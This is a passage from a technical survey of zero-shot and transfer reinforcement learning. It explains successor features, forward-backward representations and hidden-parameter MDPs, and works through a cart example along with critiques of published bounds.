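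The bound grows quickly with the mismatch. With γ = 0.9, φmax = 1, weights of length 1, an old task with exactly the new reward, and no learning error, the bound is 40 if κⱼ = 0.02 for every old task. Since rewards lie between −1 and 1, every policy's return is already within 20 of the optimum, so the bound adds no information.

Nikulski and colleagues tested the method on a grid of three rows and four columns, where moves sometimes slip sideways. They trained it on four environments that combined two probabilities of moving as intended (0.65 and 0.95) with two penalties per step (0.02 and 0.2). They then tested it on 620 combinations of probability and penalty. It chose the optimal action in 93.6% of states on average. Universal successor features, a version that conditions on the policy but not the dynamics, reached 86.7% after training on the same environments.

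In these tests the agent received the true weights w and p, and almost every test combination lay inside the training range, so the experiment shows interpolation with known parameters. In a separate test, the agent had 50 steps to estimate both sets of weights. It adapted in all the new environments, while the alternatives adapted only in some. Nikulski and colleagues supplied the features for both reward and dynamics, and leave learning them to future work.

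### Forward-backward representations

With successor features, someone has to choose φ and a set of old policies. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, learn both from transitions without rewards. They start from the successor measure. For a later state-action pair x, M^π(s,a,x) is the expected discounted number of visits to x after the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π. In a finite environment,

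Q^π(s,a) = Σ M^π(s,a,x) r(x), summing over pairs x.

M^π contains everything about the dynamics and the policy that the return depends on, but a full table needs an entry for every pair of pairs. The forward-backward method, or FB, approximates it with two learned functions:

M^{π_z}(s,a,x) ≈ F(s,a,z) · B(x) ρ(x).

F and B return vectors with d coordinates, ρ(x) is the share of the training data at x, and z is a vector that selects a policy. Roughly, F represents where the agent will go and B represents how it can get to x. Substituting the product into the formula for Q gives

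Q^{π_z}(s,a) = F(s,a,z) · z_r, where z_r = Σ ρ(x) B(x) r(x).

Touati and Ollivier define the policy for each z as

π_z(s) = argmaxₐ F(s,a,z) · z.

When z = z_r, the policy picks the action that maximises F(s,a,z_r) · z_r, which is the policy's own value for that action under the reward r. A policy that takes the best action in every state according to its own values is optimal. So if the factorisation is exact, this choice of z gives an optimal policy for every bounded reward.

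At test time, the agent computes z_r by averaging B(x)r(x) over stored data, then runs π_z with z = z_r, without planning. To reach a known goal, it can set z to B(goal). To avoid certain states, it can subtract a multiple of their B vectors from z. During training, the agent samples many random values of z and fits F and B using a Bellman equation for the successor measure. This requires varied transitions but no rewards.

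### What a finite representation leaves out

*Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) says that successor features cover only rewards that are weighted sums of φ, while FB "apparently covers any reward". *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also says that FB can represent any reward in theory. But the theory relies on an exact factorisation, and *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that this requires d to be at least the number of state-action pairs. That number is 40 for a robot with ten rooms and four moves, and infinite for the cart.

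They show that with fewer coordinates, the error in the predicted optimal values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. Touati and Ollivier prove that if F · B differs from M/ρ by at most ε on average, the loss is at most 3ε/(1−γ) times the largest reward. The two results are compatible because this bound grows with the largest reward, and ε cannot reach zero when d is small.

In practice, however, FB with a limited d is close to successor features with a learned φ. Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, note that F can be read as the successor features of a linear transformation of B. Two rewards with the same z_r get the same policy, even if their best policies differ, and a reward uncorrelated with B gets z_r = 0. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) states that a least-squares fit of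 the reward is guaranteed to lead to an optimal policy if the reward is a weighted sum of the learned features.

If users know which variables future rewards will depend on, they can train B on those variables alone. In the game Ms. Pac-Man, Touati and Ollivier trained B only on the player's position, so the method could use its coordinates for rewards that depend on position.

FB is also hard to train. F and B must describe the policies π_z, but F also defines those policies, so each update to F changes the training target. Zheng and colleagues could not prove convergence with the standard argument, and FB had difficulty converging in small experiments. Their alternative, one-step FB, learns the successor measure of the fixed policy that collected the data, then chooses the action with the highest value under that policy. In theory, this gives only one step of improvement over that policy.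 One-step FB still scored 24% higher than FB on average across ten domains, which suggests that stable training mattered more in those domains than FB's stronger theoretical guarantee.

The formula that converts a reward into z can also choose a poor z. Sikchi and colleagues kept the pretrained policy network fixed and searched for a better z using real episodes of the new task. Across 64 tasks, including 45 for a simulated humanoid, this improved performance by 10–40% within a few tens of episodes, so the pretrained networks already contained better policies than the ones the formula selected. The search adjusts only a few hundred numbers, compared with millions in the policy network, but it requires the agent to act in the new task and observe rewards. One of their two search methods also requires resetting the environment to earlier states.

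The humanoid model came from *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025), which adds imitation of unlabelled movements to FB. Researchers call such systems behaviour foundation models. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines them for one given dynamical system, so the name may suggest more generality than they have. FB has the same weakness as ψ when the dynamics change, and it can also fail when its training data mix several transition functions.

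### Choosing a route

| Route | What the agent stores | What a new reward requires | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replanning | A transition model | A score for predicted states and a search at every step | Model errors that accumulate over the plan |
| Successor features with GPI | ψ for each old policy | Weights w and a dot product for each policy and action | No old policy close to what the task needs |
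| Forward-backward | F and B | One average to find z | Details of the reward that B does not capture |

Replanning is preferable when data are scarce, when the new reward is unlike any the agent has prepared for, or when the dynamics may change later. It requires time to search and a model that stays accurate over the whole plan. If the model is accurate enough but planning is too slow, the agent can train a policy to copy the planner's actions.

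Successor features work well when the reward is a known combination of a few quantities. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a producer whose production line is stable but whose prices vary. Each new set of prices gives a new w, and the producer can learn policies in advance for a range of prices. When a new w is far from all those with stored policies, it is worth learning another policy and adding it to the set.

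Forward-backward (FB) representations suit an agent that will face many unforeseen rewards in one environment, must act quickly and has plenty of varied data. For a single reward known in advance, ordinary training is likely to do better, because FB spreads its capacity over rewards the agent will never receive. If a few trial episodes are possible, searching over z takes little compute and is worth trying before retraining the whole policy.

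## Transferring to a task whose dynamics have changed

Suppose the agent has to hold a speed of 0.5 with a cart it has never driven. The agent has learned one transition function T(s'|s,a,θ) for all carts, so only θ, the mass, is unknown. Usually, the agent acts for a few steps, estimates θ from the transitions, and gives the estimate to the model or the policy as an input.

If the agent already knows the drag, each full push gives one measurement of 0.1/m, namely v' − 0.95v. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, the average of 25 measurements has a standard error of 0.01/√25 = 0.002. If that average is 0.050, the one-standard-error range for 0.1/m is 0.048 to 0.052, which puts the mass between about 1.92 and 2.08. Holding a speed of 0.5 takes a force of m/4, so the agent pushes with a force between 0.48 and 0.52. If the true mass is 2, the cart settles at a speed between 0.48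 and 0.52.

An agent that pushes only weakly learns almost nothing about the mass. With pushes of 0.05, the standard error after 25 transitions is 0.04, so the one-standard-error range for the mass is 1.1 to 10, and the two-standard-error range has no upper limit. It would take 10,000 of these small pushes to match the precision of 25 full pushes.

Holding a steady speed also doesn't reveal the mass or the drag if both are unknown. A cart of mass 1 on a dry track and a cart of mass 5 on ice (drag factor 0.99) both stay at a speed of 0.5 under a constant push of 0.25. An agent that performs its task smoothly may therefore never learn which cart it has. *Learning What Matters* (2026) addresses this by training a policy to earn reward while also collecting data that helps estimate the hidden parameters.

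The agent does not always need to know every physical parameter. Doubling both the cart's mass and its motor's strength does not change how the cart responds, so only their ratio matters. *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026) groups parameter settings that produce approximately the same behaviour in the task, and learns a representation of the groups.

### From weighted sums to neural networks

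Doshi-Velez and Konidaris wrote each change in the state as a weighted sum of shared functions in the original hidden-parameter MDP. Once training has fixed the functions, a Gaussian belief about the weights stays Gaussian after every transition, which makes inference fast. For the cart, the weight is w = 1/m, and a push of size a adds (0.1a)²/0.01² = 100a² to the precision of the estimate (one divided by its variance).

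The agent bases its initial belief about w on the training tasks. Suppose this belief puts w at about 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.25, which is a precision of 16. Twenty-five full pushes on a cart of mass 2 add 2,500 to the precision and, if the measurements are right on average, move the estimate to 0.502. If the pushes are only 0.05, they add 6.25 and the estimate moves only to 0.68. The agent then takes the mass to be about 1.5, and the cart settles at a speed of 0.37 instead of 0.5.

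The method also infers how many weights it needs and which state variables each one affects. In all five cartpole runs, it found four weights and used only the shared baseline function for the cart's position and the pole's angle, as the physics implies. On the acrobot, the agent updated its weights during each episode and its policy between episodes. The agent came close to the best possible performance within 5 episodes, while one that started from an average model took 15. The test covered 16 pairs of masses, but eight were training pairs and none lay outside the training range.

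This version required every training task to cover the same states and actions, which is impractical when the tasks are human patients, for example. *Robust and Efficient Transfer Learning with Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Killian, Konidaris and colleagues, 2017) removed the requirement by feeding the state, the action and θ into a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights. The network can represent effects of θ that depend on the state, and its uncertainty depends on both the state and θ.

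They demonstrated this with an agent moving in a plane, using two classes of task that differ in which way the actions move the agent, where a wall stands and how the wind blows. After training on one task from each class, the network's uncertainty was three times as high in regions the agent had visited only in the other class. After a single exploratory episode in a new task, the agent outperformed four alternatives, including an average model and a version with weighted sums. However, the new task came from a familiar class, so the agent only had to recognise which one.

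In a new task, Killian and colleagues first adjust θ with the network fixed, then alternate small updates to θ and to the network, so their method is partly inference and partly fine-tuning. They found that updating the network too aggressively made it insensitive to θ, while updating θ too aggressively made the network insensitive to the state.

*Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs* (Perez, Such and Karaletsos, 2020) also lets the reward vary. It compares a single hidden vector for both dynamics and reward with a separate vector for each. The separate vectors are similar to AdaRL's separate change factors. Three factors with ten values each have 1,000 combinations, but a model that keeps the factors separate has only 30 values to learn. In a new task, the method updates only the hidden vectors, not the networks.

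The main test uses a simulated four-legged robot with one crippled leg, which must walk in a given direction. Training covered 12 of the 28 combinations of leg and direction. Both versions then walked well in the first episode of an unseen combination, and neither was better. With an entirely new direction, the version with separate vectors did best. Every leg had been crippled at least once in training, so this is evidence about transfer to new rewards rather than new dynamics.

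### Context encoders

The methods so far estimate θ by optimisation or by updating a belief. A context encoder is a network trained to map recent transitions, in one pass, to a vector z that stands in for θ. In *Context-aware Dynamics Model for Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2020) give the encoder the last K actions and state changes. They train it together with two models that receive z, one predicting the next state from the current one and the other predicting the current state from the next. Both models must make these predictions over several future steps with the same z, which encourages the encoder to store lasting properties, such as a mass, instead of details of the latest movement.

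Lee and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots and classic control tasks, with masses, lengths and damping outside the training range. Its performance dropped less than that of ensembles of ordinary models or meta-learned models that adapt by gradient steps. They also gave the learned context z to a policy trained with PPO, and this policy generalised better than policies given other learned contexts.

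### HiP-BMDP

When the agent sees only images, it has to learn the state as well. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on hidden-parameter block MDPs (HiP-BMDPs), train an image encoder, a transition model T and a table that assigns a vector θᵢ to each training task i. For transitions from two tasks i and j, the loss is

( ‖θᵢ − θⱼ‖ − W₂(T(sᵢ,aᵢ,θᵢ), T(sⱼ,aⱼ,θⱼ)) )² + ‖T(sᵢ,aᵢ,θᵢ) − sᵢ'‖² + ‖T(sⱼ,aⱼ,θⱼ) − sⱼ'‖².

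W₂ is a Wasserstein distance between the two predicted distributions. The last two terms, in which T stands for the predicted mean, train the model to predict the next latent state. The first term makes the distance between two task vectors match the difference between the tasks' dynamics, and does not change T. The vectors for carts of mass 2 and 3 should thus end up closer together than those for carts of mass 1 and 2. Arbitrary task labels would not show how similar the tasks are.

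The loss as printed uses a different state from each task, but the definition behind it compares two tasks in the same state and under the same action. For example, if two identical carts that nobody is pushing move at +1 and −1, their predicted next velocities are 0.95 and −0.95, so the first term pushes the two task vectors 1.9 apart although they should be equal. An implementation should evaluate both tasks at the same state and action.

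The experiments used five families of simulated robots, each with eight values of one physical parameter, such as the mass of a pole or the friction of the ground. Zhang and colleagues trained on four values and tested on two within their range and two outside it, with ten random seeds. When learning from images, HiP-BMDP scored higher than the other multi-task methods on the values outside the range in every family, although every method did worse than in training. In these tests, HiP-BMDP used the average of the θ vectors from training instead of inferring θ for the new task.

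Two other experiments did test inference. When the agent could update only θ, the transition model's error over 100-step rollouts fell much faster with the distance term than without it. In the other experiment, PEARL took state variables as inputs and had 100 steps to adapt. Adding the HiP-BMDP loss helped it reach a threshold reward sooner in cartpole and in a walking task.

### A missing factor in the transfer bound

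Zhang and colleagues also bound the error from using what an agent learned in task i in task j:

ε_R + γ(ε_T + ε_θ + ‖θᵢ − θⱼ‖₁) · Rmax/(2(1−γ)).

Here ε_R and ε_T are the reward and transition errors from merging observations, and ε_θ is the error in the estimate of θᵢ. The bound grows with 1/(1−γ), whereas the simulation lemma's bound grows with 1/(1−γ)².

The printed bound is too small. The two-state example that Lobel and Parr's bound matches exactly is a counterexample, with the steady reward of 1 as task i and the 1% risk at each step of losing all later rewards as task j. The L1 distance is 0.02, so at γ = 0.99 the printed bound is 0.99, but the values are 100 and 50.3, a difference of 49.7. The bound also fails if the theorem is read as limiting the loss from reusing a policy. If both tasks also have a safe action that pays 0.99 per step, the policy from task i still takes the risky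 action and earns 50.3 in task j, where the safe action would earn 99.

The printed bound counts only the error from using the wrong dynamics for one step. That error recurs at every step, so the bound should have another factor of 1/(1−γ), which makes it 100 times larger at γ = 0.99. The paper takes the single-task version of the bound from lecture notes without deriving it. Its appendix does include γ/(1−γ)² in a bound on the difference between two tasks' optimal values.

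A different gap in the appendix is its assumption that the value changes by at most 1 per unit of state. For an agent that always pushes right in "go right", with γ = 0.9, the value changes by 6.9 per unit of velocity. The appendix's bound for a fixed policy gives 0.45 for the light and heavy carts, but the true difference in value is 3.1. Similar tasks do still have similar values, but these numbers are not guarantees.

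### Conditioning the model or the policy

An agent with an estimate of θ can put it into a transition model and plan, or into a policy that it trained for all values of θ. Fu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Performance Bounds for Model and Policy Transfer in Hidden-Parameter MDPs*, compare the two when the estimate is off by at most ε. They assume that the model is accurate and the policy optimal whenever θ is right. If the reward depends only on the state, their bounds on the lost return simplify to

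- conditioning the model: γ · L_R · L_θ · ε / ((1−γ)(1−γL_s))
- conditioning the policy: γ · L_R · L_a · L_π · ε / ((1−γ)(1−γL_s)).

Each L is a sensitivity. L_R is the most that the reward can change per unit of state, and L_s, L_a and L_θ are the most that the next state can change per unit of state, action and θ. L_π is the most that the policy's action can change per unit of θ. (The final form of the policy bound in the paper has an extra factor of γ, which the theorem before it lacks.)

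Suppose the cart's reward is −|v − 0.5|, with γ = 0.9, θ = 1/m and masses from 1 to 2. Then L_R = 1, L_s = 0.95, and L_a and L_θ are both 0.1. The best policy tries to reach the target speed of 0.5 in one step, and L_π = 2. After 25 full pushes, the standard error of 1/m is 0.02. Setting ε to this value gives bounds of 0.12 for the model and 0.25 for the policy.

Under the paper's assumptions, planning in an accurate model with the estimate θ̂ produces the best policy for θ̂, and a policy that is optimal for every θ acts the same way when given θ̂. Apart from ties between equally good actions, the two agents therefore push equally hard and lose the same amount, so the model is no safer here. The actual loss is about 0.01 at most, because the agent sees its speed and corrects the push at every step. The two bounds differ, but they limit the same loss, so any real difference between the approaches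 has to come from imperfect learning.

Fu and colleagues tested how the bounds scale on two tasks in which a ball must reach a goal, one with an unknown goal direction and one with unknown wind. When they changed the step size and the distance to the goal, the returns of both approaches almost always moved in the direction the bounds predict. They also acknowledge that conditioning the policy often works better simply because algorithms that train policies directly are better on ordinary tasks.

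Their bound on prediction error is more useful for choosing how far ahead to plan. After n steps, the error is at most

L_θ · ε · (1 + L_s + L_s² + … + L_sⁿ⁻¹).

For the cart, the bound never exceeds 0.1 × 0.02/0.05 = 0.04, which equals the error in its settled speed under a full push. If L_s is above 1, as it is for a pole about to fall, the bound grows exponentially with n.

The choice between a conditioned policy and a conditioned model depends on whether the reward may also change. A conditioned policy can act immediately but works only for the rewards it was trained on. If the agent has time to plan, a conditioned model can handle a new mass and a new reward together.

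### Forward-backward representations with mixed dynamics

Forward-backward (FB) representations, like successor features, store results that depend on the dynamics. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) describes the problems that arise when the training data come from several transition functions.

Suppose an agent stands between two doors and sees only its own coordinates. Half of the training layouts have only the left door open, and the other half have only the right door open. The forward network F receives the same inputs in both cases, so it learns an average in which each door leads to the goal half of the time, which is true of neither layout. An agent that tries the left door when it is shut stays where it is, sees the same coordinates and tries the left door again. In two maze environments, ordinary FB did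 no better than random actions.

Bobrin and colleagues also prove a bound on lost return. Apart from estimation error, this bound cannot shrink as the number of training environments grows. The theorem allows each environment its own policy vector, so it describes a network with too little capacity. The doors are a simpler explanation, because F lacks the information it needs there, however large it is.

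Belief-FB supplies that information. A transformer reads a set of transitions, ignoring their order, and produces a vector h. It learns to produce h by training with a second network that uses h to predict next states, with no rewards or task labels. F then receives h along with the usual policy vector z. Because h differs between "left door open" and "right door open", F can represent the two futures separately. The backward network B stays the same for all environments, since giving it h made the results worse. In a new environment, the agent computes h from one short trajectory of random actions and needs no further training.

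Rotation-FB also changes which policies the agent practises. Ordinary FB draws z equally from all directions, whereas Rotation-FB draws it from a cone around h so that policies for environments with different dynamics occupy different parts of the space and interfere less. The width of the cone needs tuning, because wide cones overlap and narrow ones leave few policies for each environment.

The table gives average scores over five seeds. PointMass is a maze with random walls, AntWind is a four-legged robot in wind from different directions, and Scene is a manipulation task with varying friction. "Label" is FB with the environment's number as an extra input.

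| Method | PointMass, seen | PointMass, unseen | AntWind, seen | AntWind, unseen | Scene, seen | Scene, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB | 0.20 | 0.10 | 390 | 250 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| HILP | 0.45 | 0.25 | 410 | 410 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Label | 0.92 | 0.08 | 780 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Belief-FB | 0.76 | 0.45 | 680 | 550 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Rotation-FB | 0.88 | 0.55 | 740 | 640 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

The label works best in familiar environments but fails completely in new ones, as expected of a lookup table. The two new methods, Belief-FB and Rotation-FB, keep most of their advantage over FB on unseen dynamics. In a fourth environment, four rooms with movable doorways, the scores on unseen layouts were 0.15 for FB, 0.40 for Belief-FB and 0.61 for Rotation-FB.

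Some test dynamics differ more from the training dynamics than others. In AntWind, the test winds come from a quarter of the circle left out of training, with training directions on both sides. Scene is a harder test because its test friction (0.1 to 0.3) is outside the training range (0.4 to 1.0). Belief-FB improved rapidly up to about 25 training layouts and hardly at all after that. It did poorly when it computed h from a trajectory shorter than one 100-step episode. Bobrin and colleagues warn that random exploration may not reveal the dynamics of more complex environments.

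### Outside the training range

An agent that infers θ can sometimes predict correctly even with a wrong formula, such as the straight line 0.15 − 0.05m for the effect of a push. If someone weighs a cart of mass 3 and enters m = 3, the model wrongly predicts that pushes have no effect. If the agent instead infers m from the cart's motion, it gets the wrong mass, 2.33, but predicts pushes correctly, because 0.15 − 0.05 × 2.33 gives the true effect of 0.033.

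This works only when some value of θ reproduces the new dynamics for every state and action, and inference can find that value. A belief centred on the training tasks pulls the estimate towards them, and a context encoder may produce an arbitrary vector for transitions unlike those it was trained on. Even if the estimate is perfect, a policy conditioned on θ may perform poorly because it was never trained at the new value.

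### When θ changes during an episode

Suppose that the heavy cart drops half its load after 25 full pushes. After another 25 pushes, an agent that averages all its data estimates 0.1/m as 0.075, with a standard error of 0.0014. This implies a mass of 1.33, which the cart never had, and the small standard error makes the estimate look reliable. An agent that uses only the latest 25 transitions has the right estimate by then, but when the mass stays constant, its estimates are noisier than those based on all the data.

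Context encoders such as that of Lee and colleagues already have this short memory, because they read only the last K transitions. In a small cartpole example by Perez and colleagues, the goal moved without warning, and continued inference changed the estimate of the goal but not the estimates of the pole's length or the motor's strength. That model used the true equations, so it had only these parameters to infer. If θ changes in a regular way, the agent can model how it changes. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) gives the hidden parameter its own transition function within an episode, and *Ada-Diffuser* (2026) describes extensions in which the parameter changes from one episode to the next.

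### New mechanisms

Suppose a headwind lowers the heavy cart's velocity by 0.03 per step, and every training task took place indoors, without wind. No mass reproduces the wind's effect on every push. If the agent makes only full pushes to the right, each appears to add 0.02 instead of 0.05, so the agent infers a mass of 5, which fits all the data. But the model then predicts that a full push to the left will change the velocity by −0.02, apart from drag, when the real change is −0.08.

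Pushing in both directions exposes the problem. The estimated mass is then correct, at 2, but the predictions are too high by 0.03 at every step, three times the standard deviation of the noise. An error that remains after the agent has found the best θ indicates that θ is not enough, but does not show why. *Online Learning of Heterogeneous Locomotion Dynamics under Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) notes that large prediction errors can come from incomplete learning as well as from changes in hidden conditions. Returning to a state and action that training covered well helps to distinguish these causes, since a trained model should be accurate there unless something has changed.

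### Robust policies

An agent can also avoid inferring θ by using a robust policy, which takes only the state as input and is trained to perform acceptably across a range of θ, either on average (often by randomising the simulator's parameters) or in the worst case. For "go right", such a policy does as well as one that is given the mass, because a full push is best for every mass.

Feedback makes robust policies better than one might expect. With a target speed of 0.5, a constant push of 1/3 leaves both carts off by 0.17. The rule

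a = 0.375 + 5(0.5 − v)

pushes harder when the cart is slow, and takes the two carts to 0.52 and 0.48 without any estimate of the mass. This is close to what an agent achieves after 25 exploratory pushes, and it works from the first step. A robust policy is the better choice when errors of this size are acceptable, when exploration is dangerous, or when θ changes faster than the agent can estimate it.

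A single policy that ignores differences between tasks is a poor choice when tasks need opposite actions in the same state. If some carts have a reversed motor, no rule that depends only on the velocity v can hold the target speed on all of them, but one push shows which way the motor turns. The robot with a crippled leg is a less extreme case. A single model trained on all tasks without hidden variables did worse than separate models for each task, and the models with hidden variables learned faster than either.

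### When to fine-tune

Fine-tuning means continuing to train the model or policy on data from the new task. For a familiar kind of change, inference is usually better because it estimates only a few numbers. Twenty-five transitions are enough to estimate one mass, but a network with thousands of weights can fit them in many ways, and most of those fits make wrong predictions at speeds the cart did not reach.

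The agent has to fine-tune its model to handle the headwind, because the model has no input that could represent it. It should still change as little as possible. Adding one constant to the velocity equation and fitting it to 25 random full pushes gives the wind's effect to within about 0.002, and leaves the mechanism for position, the drag and the effect of mass unchanged. If the agent doesn't know which part of the model is wrong, it needs more data and has to retrain more of the model. It should keep a copy of the old model, because the next task may have no wind.

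Fine-tuning is also worthwhile when a robot will stay in its new conditions long enough to justify it. *Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics* (2026) updates a latent dynamics model after each round of deployment, then freezes the model and improves the policy in simulation on hidden conditions sampled from the learned distribution. It re-encodes the stored data from earlier rounds at every model update so that the meaning of the latent variable doesn't drift.
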